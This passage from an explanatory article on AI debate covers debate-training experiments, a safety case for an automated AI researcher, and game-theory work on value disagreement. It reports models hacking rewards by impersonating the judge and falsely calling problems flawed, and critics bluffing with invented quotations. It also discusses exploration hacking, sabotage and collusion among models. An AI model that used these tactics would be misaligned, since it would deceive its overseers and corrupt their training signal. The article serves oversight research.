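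Accuracy after the last stage overstates the benefit of diversity. The diverse panels of seven were right 61.3% of the time before the debate, so the debate and discussion raised their accuracy by only 3 points. They began about 11 points ahead of the identical panels, partly because their members were less likely to adopt a false belief when assigned one. Some members may therefore have had correct knowledge to share. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so either could have caused the improvement.

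Carro and colleagues did not test voting by diverse AI panels, the most direct test of the jury argument. Using different models may not be enough, because they often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries from a set of five small models, and the best was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Better ways of combining scores can't correct a bias that most of the panel shares. *RoPoLL* shows that a single corrupted judge can distort a simple average without limit, and offers a method that tolerates corruption, but only in up to half of the panel.

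The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment also had little opportunity for judge hacking, because they defended assigned statements and nobody had trained them against these judges. The results therefore show how panels respond to ordinary persuasive arguments, but not whether they can resist a debater that has learned which errors their members share.

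## Training models by debate

The earlier experiments tested whether debate made judges more accurate, but training debaters to win, as the 2018 proposal intended, succeeds if it makes the model's own answers more accurate.

### From a verdict to a reward

In training, a model called the generator answers a question, such as a mathematics problem. A critic, which can be the same model with different instructions, then argues that the answer is wrong, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind turned the verdict into a reward by asking the judge eight times. If six of the eight votes favor the generator, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The two rewards add up to 1, so each side can gain only at the other's expense.

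The model attempts each solution or critique several times, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. The judge is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it.

The generator learns from the differences between scores. A harsh judge that gives right solutions 0.3 and wrong ones 0.1 still pushes the generator towards right solutions, but a judge that gives every solution 0 provides no training signal.

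Only the generator's first answer matters after training, as in the 2018 proposal. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team compares the critic to a defense attorney, who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. The team considers the method to be working if the generator's answers are correct and well-intentioned, even if the critic lies.

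The simpler alternative is to leave out the critic and reward the generator whenever the judge approves of its solution. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without getting better at the task.

### The DeepMind experiment

The DeepMind team trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the generator and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. Half of the problems were for training and half for testing, and they resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training.

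The team compared three sources of reward: the judge alone, the judge with a critic, and the true answers. Training on the true answers gave a rough upper limit on what the other two methods could achieve. For those two methods, the team used the true answers only to measure the results.

To detect reward hacking, the researchers tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for verdicts that have no relation to the truth:

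MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions that it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects, and FP is the number of wrong solutions that it accepts.

Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 56 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.59 and the MCC is 0.65. The generator then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 right solutions and 24 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.92 and the MCC falls to 0.29, although the generator is no better at mathematics.

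Something similar happened when the team trained the generator with the judge alone. The generator began to insert comments into its solutions that were written as if by the judge or the critic. Thirty percent of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% it almost always did. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.

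With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation did not appear, but the generator still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | What happened after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

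The critic raised peak accuracy by about 2 points, which is 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this is too high because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The stability after the peak matters more in practice. To stop training at the peak, a developer has to know when accuracy starts to fall, which requires the true answers, and a developer who had those wouldn't need a judge. Without them, the developer could easily train too long and end up with a much worse model than they would expect from the table.

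Reward hacking also spread easily from one problem to another. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, hacking began sooner. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. A trick the generator learns on a few problems can therefore work on most others.

Two simpler remedies failed. Having the judge compare two solutions and pick the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended partly on things other than correctness. Requiring the generator to write its solution in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and did not prevent the later decline.

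### How the critic won by length

The favorable results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, because when nearly every solution loses, the scores no longer distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

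The team therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate.

The 150-word limit reduces one form of manipulation, but a subtle error may take more words to explain, so the limit may also prevent the critic from explaining it adequately to the judge. The limit controls only length, and the critic still learned to complain about ambiguities in a problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints won some of the judge's votes but rarely a majority.

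Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Under one set of instructions, it was to confirm correct solutions, and under another, it was only to give the strongest evidence against them. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, whichever instructions it had received, because conceding lowered its reward.

The critic also has the advantage of moving second, because it can tailor its objection to the solution, whereas the generator has to prepare for any objection. The DeepMind team considers this partly desirable, because it forces the generator to write very convincing solutions.

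In a separate test, the team rewarded the critic based on the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The model could therefore recognise errors that it had trouble getting the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or its initial verdicts were too hard to change.

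### Weaker judges and models told to mislead

The judge mattered even more when it was weaker. When the team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic relied mostly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it.

Allowing the generator a rebuttal made the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable, and the generator became nearly as accurate as it was with the standard judge and no rebuttal. But the rebuttals contained accusations and words in capital letters, so the better results did not show that the arguments had improved. With the standard judge, rebuttals made no difference, much as Elasky and colleagues had found for judges that checked objections themselves.

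In another test, the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and the generator's peak accuracy was about the same as without it. Right answers were presumably easier to defend, so they earned higher rewards. When the researchers also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but the generator still became about as accurate.

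This is only a mild test of manipulation, because a model following an instruction to answer wrongly has no goal of its own to protect. At first the model sometimes revealed that it was answering wrongly on purpose, writing in one case that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer." A model acting to preserve a harmful tendency could behave very differently.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

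*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The critic harshly condemned correct solutions, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

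The generator can still become more accurate in these conditions, as long as right solutions lose less often than wrong ones. If the critic defeats 90% of right solutions and 99% of wrong ones, a right solution receives ten times the reward of a wrong one on average. But the judge's verdicts are then of little use for checking individual answers.

Several differences could explain why the DeepMind judge held up better. The DeepMind team points to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of its problems and recognise most errors. To leave room for improvement, they limited how long it could reason. But a critic that faces mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it can usually win only by inventing some.

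The judge's strength probably mattered too, since DeepMind's weakened judge also fell for invented errors. DeepMind's word limit may have helped. Speaking order is a less likely explanation, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment.

### Whether the critic needs training

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment tested whether a trained critic helps more than an untrained one. Because training is expensive, they imitated its effects by choosing among responses that a model had already written. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results.

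To simulate training the generator, the researchers calculated what would happen if they drew *n* solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. If there are *N* solutions and a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom, the chance of keeping it is (*k*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. A larger *n* therefore simulates stronger pressure on the generator to produce solutions that the judge scores highly. They simulated training the critic in the same way, by favoring the critiques that lowered a solution's score the most.

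Without a critic, stronger selection on programming problems raised the judge's scores but made the solutions less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this decline. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Adding rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

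This seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary experiments, in which using a critic that did not learn during training worked no better than using no critic. The reason may be that selection only chooses among the solutions a model already writes for each question, whereas during training a model can find a trick on one question and learn to use it on others, as happened with the comments that posed as the judge. A fixed critic may catch ordinary mistakes well but miss a new trick, which a critic trained alongside the generator can learn to expose.

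The Arcadia Alignment result is also uncertain. The experiment used few questions, the models had no private reasoning, and noise could have hidden small benefits from a better critic. The researchers suggest that training the critic may help only under stronger pressure, once the generator has learned to get around an ordinary critic.

### Earlier training and a failed attempt

In the first successful experiment with debate training, Arnesen and colleagues raised judges' accuracy by about 4 percentage points by training the debaters. An earlier attempt by another researcher had produced no significant gain. But each debater had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would lead a model to choose better answers itself.

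In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on the prover-estimator game. In this game, one model splits a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the final subclaims.

Neither player clearly improved. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's estimates stayed close to 50%, even though it could read the passage. The prover often produced subclaims barely related to the original claim, and its average reward was mostly negative.

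Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that favor honesty in theory may not produce honest models in training. They regard this as a structural problem, not just a result of using small models. Their evidence for that is weak, because the smallest model's prover hardly changed during training. This setup failed to teach the game, so the experiment can't show how a model would behave after learning to play it well.

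The setup also differed from the original game, in which the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on individual subclaims, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 for true and 0 for false). An estimator that always assigns a probability of 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 whether the subclaim is true or false. The debates were short, and none tested obfuscated arguments, the problem the game was designed to solve.

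The failure shows that debate training needs models that already have some of the relevant skills. DeepMind's model could already write solutions and find some of the errors in them, so training had useful behavior to reinforce. The small Llama models could not reliably split a claim into relevant parts or judge those parts. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator and improving the subclaims separately before the two models compete.

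### What a safety case would need

Better answers to mathematics problems do not show that a model is safe to use. Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to prove in a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it and could sabotage the work by producing false results.

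The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it might run for 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data center. The argument that this is safe has four claims:

| Claim | What it needs | What the training experiments show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | Evidence that training has settled and that the agent isn't holding back | DeepMind's training appeared to settle; Guan and Hou's models barely learned |
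| Playing well leads to correct answers | A sound protocol and accurate human judgements | A critic can help on mathematics, but it can also fool the judge |
| The error rate stays low during use | Further training while the agent works | Not tested |
| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | A setting in which a few mistakes do little damage | Not tested |

The first claim holds only if there is a good strategy that the models have enough computing power to use, and if training finds it. DeepMind looked for signs that learning had settled by pairing generators with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of the training, neither side showed clear further improvement. This suggests that both had stopped finding better moves, but there might be a much better strategy that neither had tried.

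A model might also avoid a strategy deliberately, which is called **exploration hacking**. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so a model could protect a harmful tendency by never using the arguments that would expose it. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an **exploration guarantee**, which is evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial rewards by leaving strategies untried.

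Nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee. One suggestion is to hold the generator fixed and keep training the critic. If the generator's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Another is to draw many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much a model should be able to discover. Buhl and colleagues expect developers will also need new ways to examine a model's internal workings. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have tried to create models that deliberately underperform on some debate topics but not others, so researchers can study the problem directly.

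The second claim is that a model that plays the game well will usually be correct. Developers can't check this against true answers in the cases where they most need debate. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine an exhaustive debate in which every possible argument is made and a judge assesses every branch. The developer would have to show that the real debate gives nearly the same result as this imaginary one, and that the imaginary one is usually right. Obfuscated arguments could make the two results differ, and predictable human errors could make the imaginary debate's result wrong.

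For this claim, the safety case counts any wrong answer as an error, whether or not it was intentionally misleading. DeepMind's debate-trained model answered about 25% of the test problems incorrectly. Training on true answers still left an error rate of about 23%, so most of these errors probably reflect the difficulty of the problems. But the safety case requires a low error rate regardless of the cause.

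The third claim depends on continued training. While the agent is in use, developers submit its work to debate and regularly retrain the agent on the results. If the training signal were perfect, the total loss compared with a fully aligned system would grow at most in proportion to the square root of the number of decisions, so 100 times as many decisions would make this limit only ten times as large. The limit also grows with the harm that a single decision can do and with the delay before retraining.

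The fourth claim is therefore essential. Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors could be coordinated to do as much harm as possible, and try to limit what the agent can do with them. Regular resets make it harder for the agent to build on earlier sabotage. Before anyone uses one of the agent's papers, a version of the model trained to check papers debates the paper several times, and developers reject the paper if it fails even once.

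This argument would not work where a single mistake could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late. Another danger, according to the DeepMind team, is that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. The team plans to start debate training before models are misaligned enough to do this.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case of this kind, but they expect further research to help. At a conference in August 2026, Irving, one of the four, discussed scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of current approaches to AI safety. As the LessWrong user gustaf records in *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky suspected that aligning superhuman AI is beyond current human institutions, or any close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

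Despite his disagreement, Irving said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down AI development had already passed. The safety case does not address much of Yudkowsky's concern, because it covers only systems that are slightly superhuman. It assumes that they are not capable enough to manipulate the training process itself, which would be harder to defend for much stronger systems.

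## Why evidence cannot settle a dispute about values

DeepMind's training experiment used mathematics problems, which have answers that everyone accepts. Many decisions have no such answer, even when everyone involved has the same facts.

### Two judges and one drug

Suppose Nora and Omar sit on a committee deciding whether to approve a new painkiller. At the start of a debate, Bob says that the drug seriously harms 3% of patients, and Alice says 30%. They go through the trials, expose each other's errors and agree on 10%. Nora and Omar accept this figure. But Nora would tolerate a risk of up to 5% for this much pain relief, and Omar would tolerate up to 20%. Nora votes against the drug, Omar votes for it, and no further fact would change either vote.

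The debate was still useful, because both would have approved the drug if the true risk had been 3% and rejected it if the risk had been 30%. But when the risk is between 5% and 20%, the verdict depends on who judges.

No verdict on the drug is right for both Nora and Omar, whereas in the dispute over the shopkeeper's lease, clause 92 made one verdict right whoever the judge was. Training with Nora as the judge would reward a model for opposing the drug, and training with Omar would reward it for supporting the drug. The guarantees of completeness and soundness don't apply, because they concern claims that are true or false.

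Recursively splitting a claim into smaller ones doesn't resolve a dispute about values. The debaters can split "the committee should approve the drug" into "the risk is 10%" and "a 10% risk is acceptable for this much relief". They can keep splitting the first claim until they reach a single patient's record that any judge would read the same way. The second claim is already short enough to judge in a few seconds, and Nora and Omar judge it differently. Doubly-efficient debate allows for such differences by estimating what share of people would say yes. If half the population resembles Nora, the estimate is 50%, which describes the population but doesn't settle whether the committee should approve the drug.

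There is also no false statement to expose when Alice says that the risk is too high and Bob says that it is worth taking. Even if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as debate assumes, this gives neither of them an advantage. Presentation may decide the debate instead. Bob can accurately describe the nine patients in ten who come to no serious harm, and Alice can just as accurately describe the tenth.

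A larger panel doesn't solve the problem, because Condorcet's theorem assumes that one answer is correct. A panel with five members like Nora and four like Omar rejects the drug, and replacing one of the five with someone like Omar reverses the decision. A larger panel gives a more precise measure of the balance of opinion, but it doesn't get closer to a truth about the drug.

If Nora were deciding only for herself, her own limit would settle the matter, as in the holiday example.

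### Claims that nobody can check

Nora and Omar had the same facts. People who want different things may not even have that in common, because each has a reason to distort what they tell the others. Aumann's agreement theorem, for example, requires honest reports.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows something that a listener needs to know but can't verify. Economists call this **cheap talk**, because a false message carries no more penalty for the speaker than a true one. Suppose a specialist knows which dose of a drug, from 0 to 100 mg, would suit a patient best, and every dose in that range is equally likely to be the best one. The specialist cares more about pain relief than the patient does, so wants the patient to take 5 mg more than the patient would choose with full information.

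If the patient believed any number the specialist gave, the specialist would overstate it by 5 mg. A patient who expected this would subtract 5 mg, so the specialist would have reason to add 10 mg, and so on. The specialist can therefore reliably communicate only broad categories, not exact numbers, and the most informative arrangement has three categories.

| What the specialist says | Best dose for the patient | Dose the patient takes |
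|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 13.3 mg | 6.7 mg |
| Medium | 13.3 to 46.7 mg | 30 mg |
| High | 46.7 to 100 mg | 73.3 mg |

The specialist now has no reason to lie. If the best dose is 10 mg, the specialist would like the patient to take 15 mg. Saying "low" leads to 6.7 mg, which is 8.3 mg less than the specialist wants, and saying "medium" leads to 30 mg, which is 15 mg more.

At each boundary between categories, the specialist's preferred dose must be halfway between the two doses the patient might take, or the specialist would misreport cases near the boundary. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) derives from this condition that each category must be wider than the one before by four times the difference in aims, which is 20 mg here. Three such categories fit into 100 mg, but four would need more than 120 mg. Seven would fit if the specialist wanted only 1 mg more than the patient, but at 25 mg more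 there would be only one category, so the patient would learn nothing.

The specialist and the patient would both do better on average if the specialist were less vague and used finer categories, but the specialist can't credibly promise to do so. Wolitzky notes that such talk is worthless when the two sides' interests are completely opposed, as in a zero-sum game.

The problem largely disappears if the specialist can show test results that the patient can verify, just as the used-car sellers could show their certificates. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes verifiable evidence and cheap talk as two ends of a range, with most real communication presumably somewhere between them.

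A second specialist can help too. In one arrangement Wolitzky describes, the listener asks two advisers and, if they disagree, does something both dislike. This threat leads both to tell the truth. Judged debate can't use it, because debate is zero-sum, so no verdict is bad for both debaters. But its debaters are rewarded for winning, not for the dose the patient takes, so the model applies more directly to group debates and panels whose members care about the decision.

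### Jurors with different standards of proof

*Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) examines a panel of three jurors who all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Each has privately seen one piece of evidence, which points to guilt or innocence and is more likely to be right than wrong. Two cautious jurors would convict only if all three pieces pointed to guilt, while the third, who is stricter, would convict if even one did. Before voting, the jurors tell one another what they saw.

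Suppose that conviction requires a unanimous vote and the strict juror has seen evidence of innocence. This juror's report can change the result only if both of the others saw evidence of guilt, since the cautious jurors would otherwise acquit. Then two of the three pieces of evidence point to guilt, which is more than enough for the strict juror. The strict juror therefore does better by claiming to have seen evidence of guilt, and the cautious jurors convict someone they would have acquitted if they had known what the strict juror really saw.

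Austen-Smith and Feddersen build on Coughlan (2000), who showed that jurors can share their evidence honestly under any voting rule if they would always agree on the verdict once they had all of it. If their standards differ and everyone knows it, no voting rule leads them to share all their evidence.

Uncertainty about the others' standards can make jurors honest again when a majority decides. The strict juror's lie still helps them if both of the others are cautious and saw evidence of guilt. But if both are strict and saw evidence of innocence, the lie convicts the defendant even though all three pieces of evidence point to innocence, which even a strict juror doesn't want. Reliable evidence makes this second case more likely, because the jurors will usually have seen evidence that points the same way. If each piece is right 80% of the time, honesty works out to be the best policy for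 both kinds of juror as long as the chance that any given juror is cautious lies between about 36% and 64%.

A unanimity rule removes this deterrent. A strict juror who lies and then learns that the others saw evidence of innocence can vote to acquit, so the juror loses nothing by lying. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that under unanimity, jurors share all their evidence only if they know that they will always want the same verdict.

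In this model, asking panel members to declare their biases before they speak removes the uncertainty about one another's preferences that kept them honest, even though it seems like good practice. This applies when the panel has only its members' word. If members can prove what they saw, as when the panel can check quotations, unanimity becomes the best rule for getting evidence into the open, and that uncertainty gets in the way.

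### Majorities that cannot find out what they want

Voters can also have directly opposed aims. In an example from *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024), residents vote on a housing tax. Landlords want the tax only if it will raise rents, and tenants want it only if it will lower them. If everyone knew the effect, landlords would get their way even with a bare majority of the voters. But each resident has only a hunch. If the tax will in fact raise rents, 75% of residents expect a rise, compared with 50% if it will lower them.

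With these hunches, landlords can be sure of getting the outcome that suits them only if they make up more than five sixths of the voters. They do best by voting against the tax whenever they expect rents to fall, and for it 80% of the time when they expect a rise. Whatever the tax's true effect, 60% of landlords then vote for the option that suits landlords. The tenants can respond by all voting the same way. If there are 80 landlords and 20 tenants, 48 landlords vote for the option that suits landlords, but the other 32 and the tenants can cast 52 votes against that option.

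The tenants don't know the true effect either, so they win only if they guess the right option. The voting also doesn't reach a stable pattern, because if the tenants always support the tax, the landlords will support it less often, which gives the tenants a reason to oppose it.

Deng and colleagues designed a better procedure. Residents report their hunches, whether they are landlords or tenants, and a figure that helps interpret the hunches. The procedure works out the likely effect of the tax, then chooses what the larger group would want. It succeeds if that group makes up more than four fifths of the voters.

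The same 80 landlords and 20 tenants show why it can't do better. If the tax will raise rents, 20 landlords mistakenly expect a fall, and the tenants can pretend to expect one too, so 40 voters report a fall. If the tax will lower rents, 40 landlords expect a fall and the tenants can pretend to expect a rise, so the reports are identical. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no procedure that treats all voters alike can beat this limit.

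In general, the larger group's share must exceed 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is how much more often people expect a rise when one is coming than when one isn't (0.25 in the example). Better evidence increases Δ and lowers the required share, which approaches one half as the evidence becomes perfect. A debate that improved everyone's information about the tax would therefore help the majority, but the tenants would have an incentive to undermine it.

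These limits assume that all the tenants can coordinate. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) restricts how many voters can act together. In its example, doves in a legislature want higher inflation to stimulate the economy and hawks want lower inflation, but nobody knows whether a policy will raise or lower it. If no group above a certain size can coordinate, even a bare majority can reliably get the outcome it would choose if it knew the facts. That condition may be hard to enforce among AI systems, since copies of one model can follow the same plan without exchanging messages.

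Both papers take the majority's informed choice as the goal. Reaching that goal would establish what the landlords want, but the tenants would still have no reason to consider that choice correct.

### Defining the right answer by reflection

Irving and Askell reply to much of this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They define the right answer to a question about values as the one a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think and help in avoiding biases. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. The person's first answer may be different, so a judge can be mistaken about their own values, which gives a debater something to correct.

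Nora's 5% limit might depend on a belief that the harm is permanent. If Bob shows that most patients recover within a month, Nora might accept a risk of 12%, which would end the dispute over this drug. The example assumed that no further fact would move her, but few real disputes separate facts from values so neatly. Irving and Askell think that values involve so many facts about the world that developers can't cleanly separate the two when they build a model. They suggest that asking people which option they prefer in light of a particular argument may be more accurate than asking which they prefer outright.

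This also gives researchers a way to test debate on values without a complete list of right answers. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés and found that whether the name sounded white or African American significantly affected the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people would agree the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could add a few steps of debate and see whether the difference in replies shrinks, as it might if arguing from the name made a debater look plainly racist.

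The difference could also grow. Irving and Askell warn that a judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. They also say that debate needs some facts the judge can check, so it is useless for deciding how a coin landed if only the debaters saw it. When Nora judges whether a 10% risk is acceptable, she is partly checking her own reaction to an argument. Nobody else can verify that reaction, and the argument may have produced it.

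### Whether reflection leads to one answer

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and has written essays on AI alignment, describes how philosophers seek reflective equilibrium. They compare their intuitions about particular cases with their general principles, and revise one or the other when they conflict. They aim for a set of views that fit together, but Carlsmith notes that they can still disagree about which fit is best.

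Suppose Nora believes nobody should take more than a 5% risk of serious harm to relieve pain. She also believes her father was right to have an operation for similar pain with a 12% risk. She can't keep both beliefs. She could raise her limit to 12% and approve the drug, or decide the operation was a mistake and reject the drug. Either change would make her views consistent, so she can't choose between them on consistency alone.

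The order of the arguments might change Nora's answer. Bob would open with her father's operation, to make a 5% limit look timid. Alice would open with patients harmed by drugs that earlier committees approved too readily, so that the operation already looks reckless when Bob brings it up. If Nora would settle on 12% after one sequence and 5% after the other, she has no single answer that she would give after reflection, and the choice of sequence would decide the verdict.

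Unlimited thinking time might remove the effect of order if Nora eventually considered every argument in every order. But an early conclusion might instead shape how she weighed everything afterwards. The definition doesn't specify which would happen, and a real debate is far too short to find out.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, makes the broader criticism in the title of his essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. A 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast episode with Armstrong adds that our values are contradictory. Nora's two beliefs about risk contradict each other. Her values are also underdefined if she has never considered this kind of drug and has no limit in mind until someone asks. A debate then can't discover her limit, because the debate helps to create it.

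This also makes manipulation harder to define, because the definition assumes that honest debate would lead to one outcome. If two honest debates could leave Nora with different limits, a debater can steer her towards either limit and point to an honest debate that would have produced it. Armstrong's own research agenda tries to identify a person's partial preferences and combine them into a **utility function**, which assigns a number to every outcome. Any such method needs a rule for resolving contradictions between those preferences, and different rules could give Nora different limits.

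Removing bias raises a similar problem because, as Duettmann (2023) points out in *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, evolution gave people both what they call values and what they call biases. Someone who learns that evolution explains their preference for family over strangers may decide to treat everyone equally, or keep the preference and regard it as love. Omar might likewise call Nora's caution an irrational fear of loss, while she calls it prudence. An instruction to remove her biases doesn't determine which of them is right. Irving and Askell acknowledge part of this difficulty, citing Sugden's objection that a person is not a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell.

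### Those who expect agreement and those who do not

Some proposals for aligning AI depend on the hope that reflection would lead people to agree. One is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea that an AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together." If people's extrapolated wishes would largely agree, Nora and Omar disagree only because neither has reflected enough, and a good debate would help them reach the same answer sooner.

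If moral questions have objectively correct answers, careful thinkers might converge on them, as mathematicians do on theorems. People's common evolutionary history could also have produced some shared values. Duettmann describes simulations by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which self-interested players repeatedly divide a resource and often come to split it equally, which many people today consider fair. However, a rule for dividing a resource is much simpler than a view about acceptable medical risk.

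Duettmann warns against relying on universal moral agreement and thinks there may be as many reflective equilibria as people. A commenter on Duettmann's essay doubts that even one person would reach a final equilibrium, because reflective people keep revising how they understand themselves. Carlsmith suspects that there may be no objectively correct way to extend moral ideas to unfamiliar cases, and that how people do it depends on human psychology. If so, people might differ in how they reflect as well as in the values they start from.

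Irving and Askell also expect disagreement to persist after reflection. They leave open whether some actions are good in an objective, universal sense, but observe that nobody can yet use this sense of "good" as a target for training. So even if moral truths exist, developers could not use them to check whether debate was finding them.

Partial convergence may be more plausible than either extreme, and it would still be valuable. If reflection moved Nora's limit from 5% to 8% and Omar's from 20% to 15%, they would agree about a drug with a 6% or 18% risk, though they would still disagree about this one.

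Duettmann doubts that people will converge but still supports debate, because it resembles the argument a person has with themselves when testing intuitions against principles. On this view, Nora could learn from a debate that her limit conflicts with her opinion of the operation, and then resolve the conflict herself. That would help her understand what she values, whether or not it brought her closer to Omar's view.

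### Whose reflection counts

If Nora and Omar still disagree after reflection, the definition gives two right answers and no way to choose between them. Irving and Askell mostly discuss one person's values, because that problem is hard enough, but they accept that what is correct may depend on the community. For example, in an experiment where one player entrusts money to another, the correct response in one community may be to return at least half, while other communities may expect something different.

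In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad separate the question of which values AI systems should follow from the technical question of how to make systems follow them. They observe that many technical proposals aim at "human preferences", but that this agreement is partly verbal because the phrase can mean different things. Nora and Omar could both endorse a system that follows human preferences while each expecting it to reach their own verdict on the drug. Carlsmith similarly argues that asking whose way of reflecting an AI system should imitate is much like asking whose values it should have.

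Irving and Askell suggest that a system that recognises such a disagreement should look for an action that is reasonable on every view, or wait while people deliberate further. Waiting is often safe, and sensible before a decision that might be catastrophic. But it isn't neutral in the case of the drug, because patients can't take the painkiller while the committee waits, which is the result Nora wanted and Omar opposed.

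Many questions about AI safety don't depend on values in this way. Carlsmith argues that nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people, escape its developers' control or lie about its motives. Nora and Omar would agree that a system shouldn't do any of these things, so a debate about whether it had done them would be about facts.

Carlsmith treats manipulation as a harder case. A system much more capable than its judges could influence them in ways they have never encountered and don't understand. It would have to extend the human idea of manipulation to those cases in the way people would want. Such a debater might move Nora from 5% to 12% through a series of honest arguments, each of which she found convincing. Omar might call that good reasoning and Nora's family might call it manipulation, even if they all agreed on exactly what the debater had said.

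## How models argue and shift when the question is moral

AI models can also debate moral questions on which people disagree, such as who was at fault in a family quarrel. Nobody can score the answers for accuracy, so researchers have instead measured which side models choose to defend, how often they change their verdicts, which facts remain at the end of the discussion and which values the speeches appeal to. These measures can show that a debate changed something, but not that the new verdict is better.

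### Choosing the judge's side

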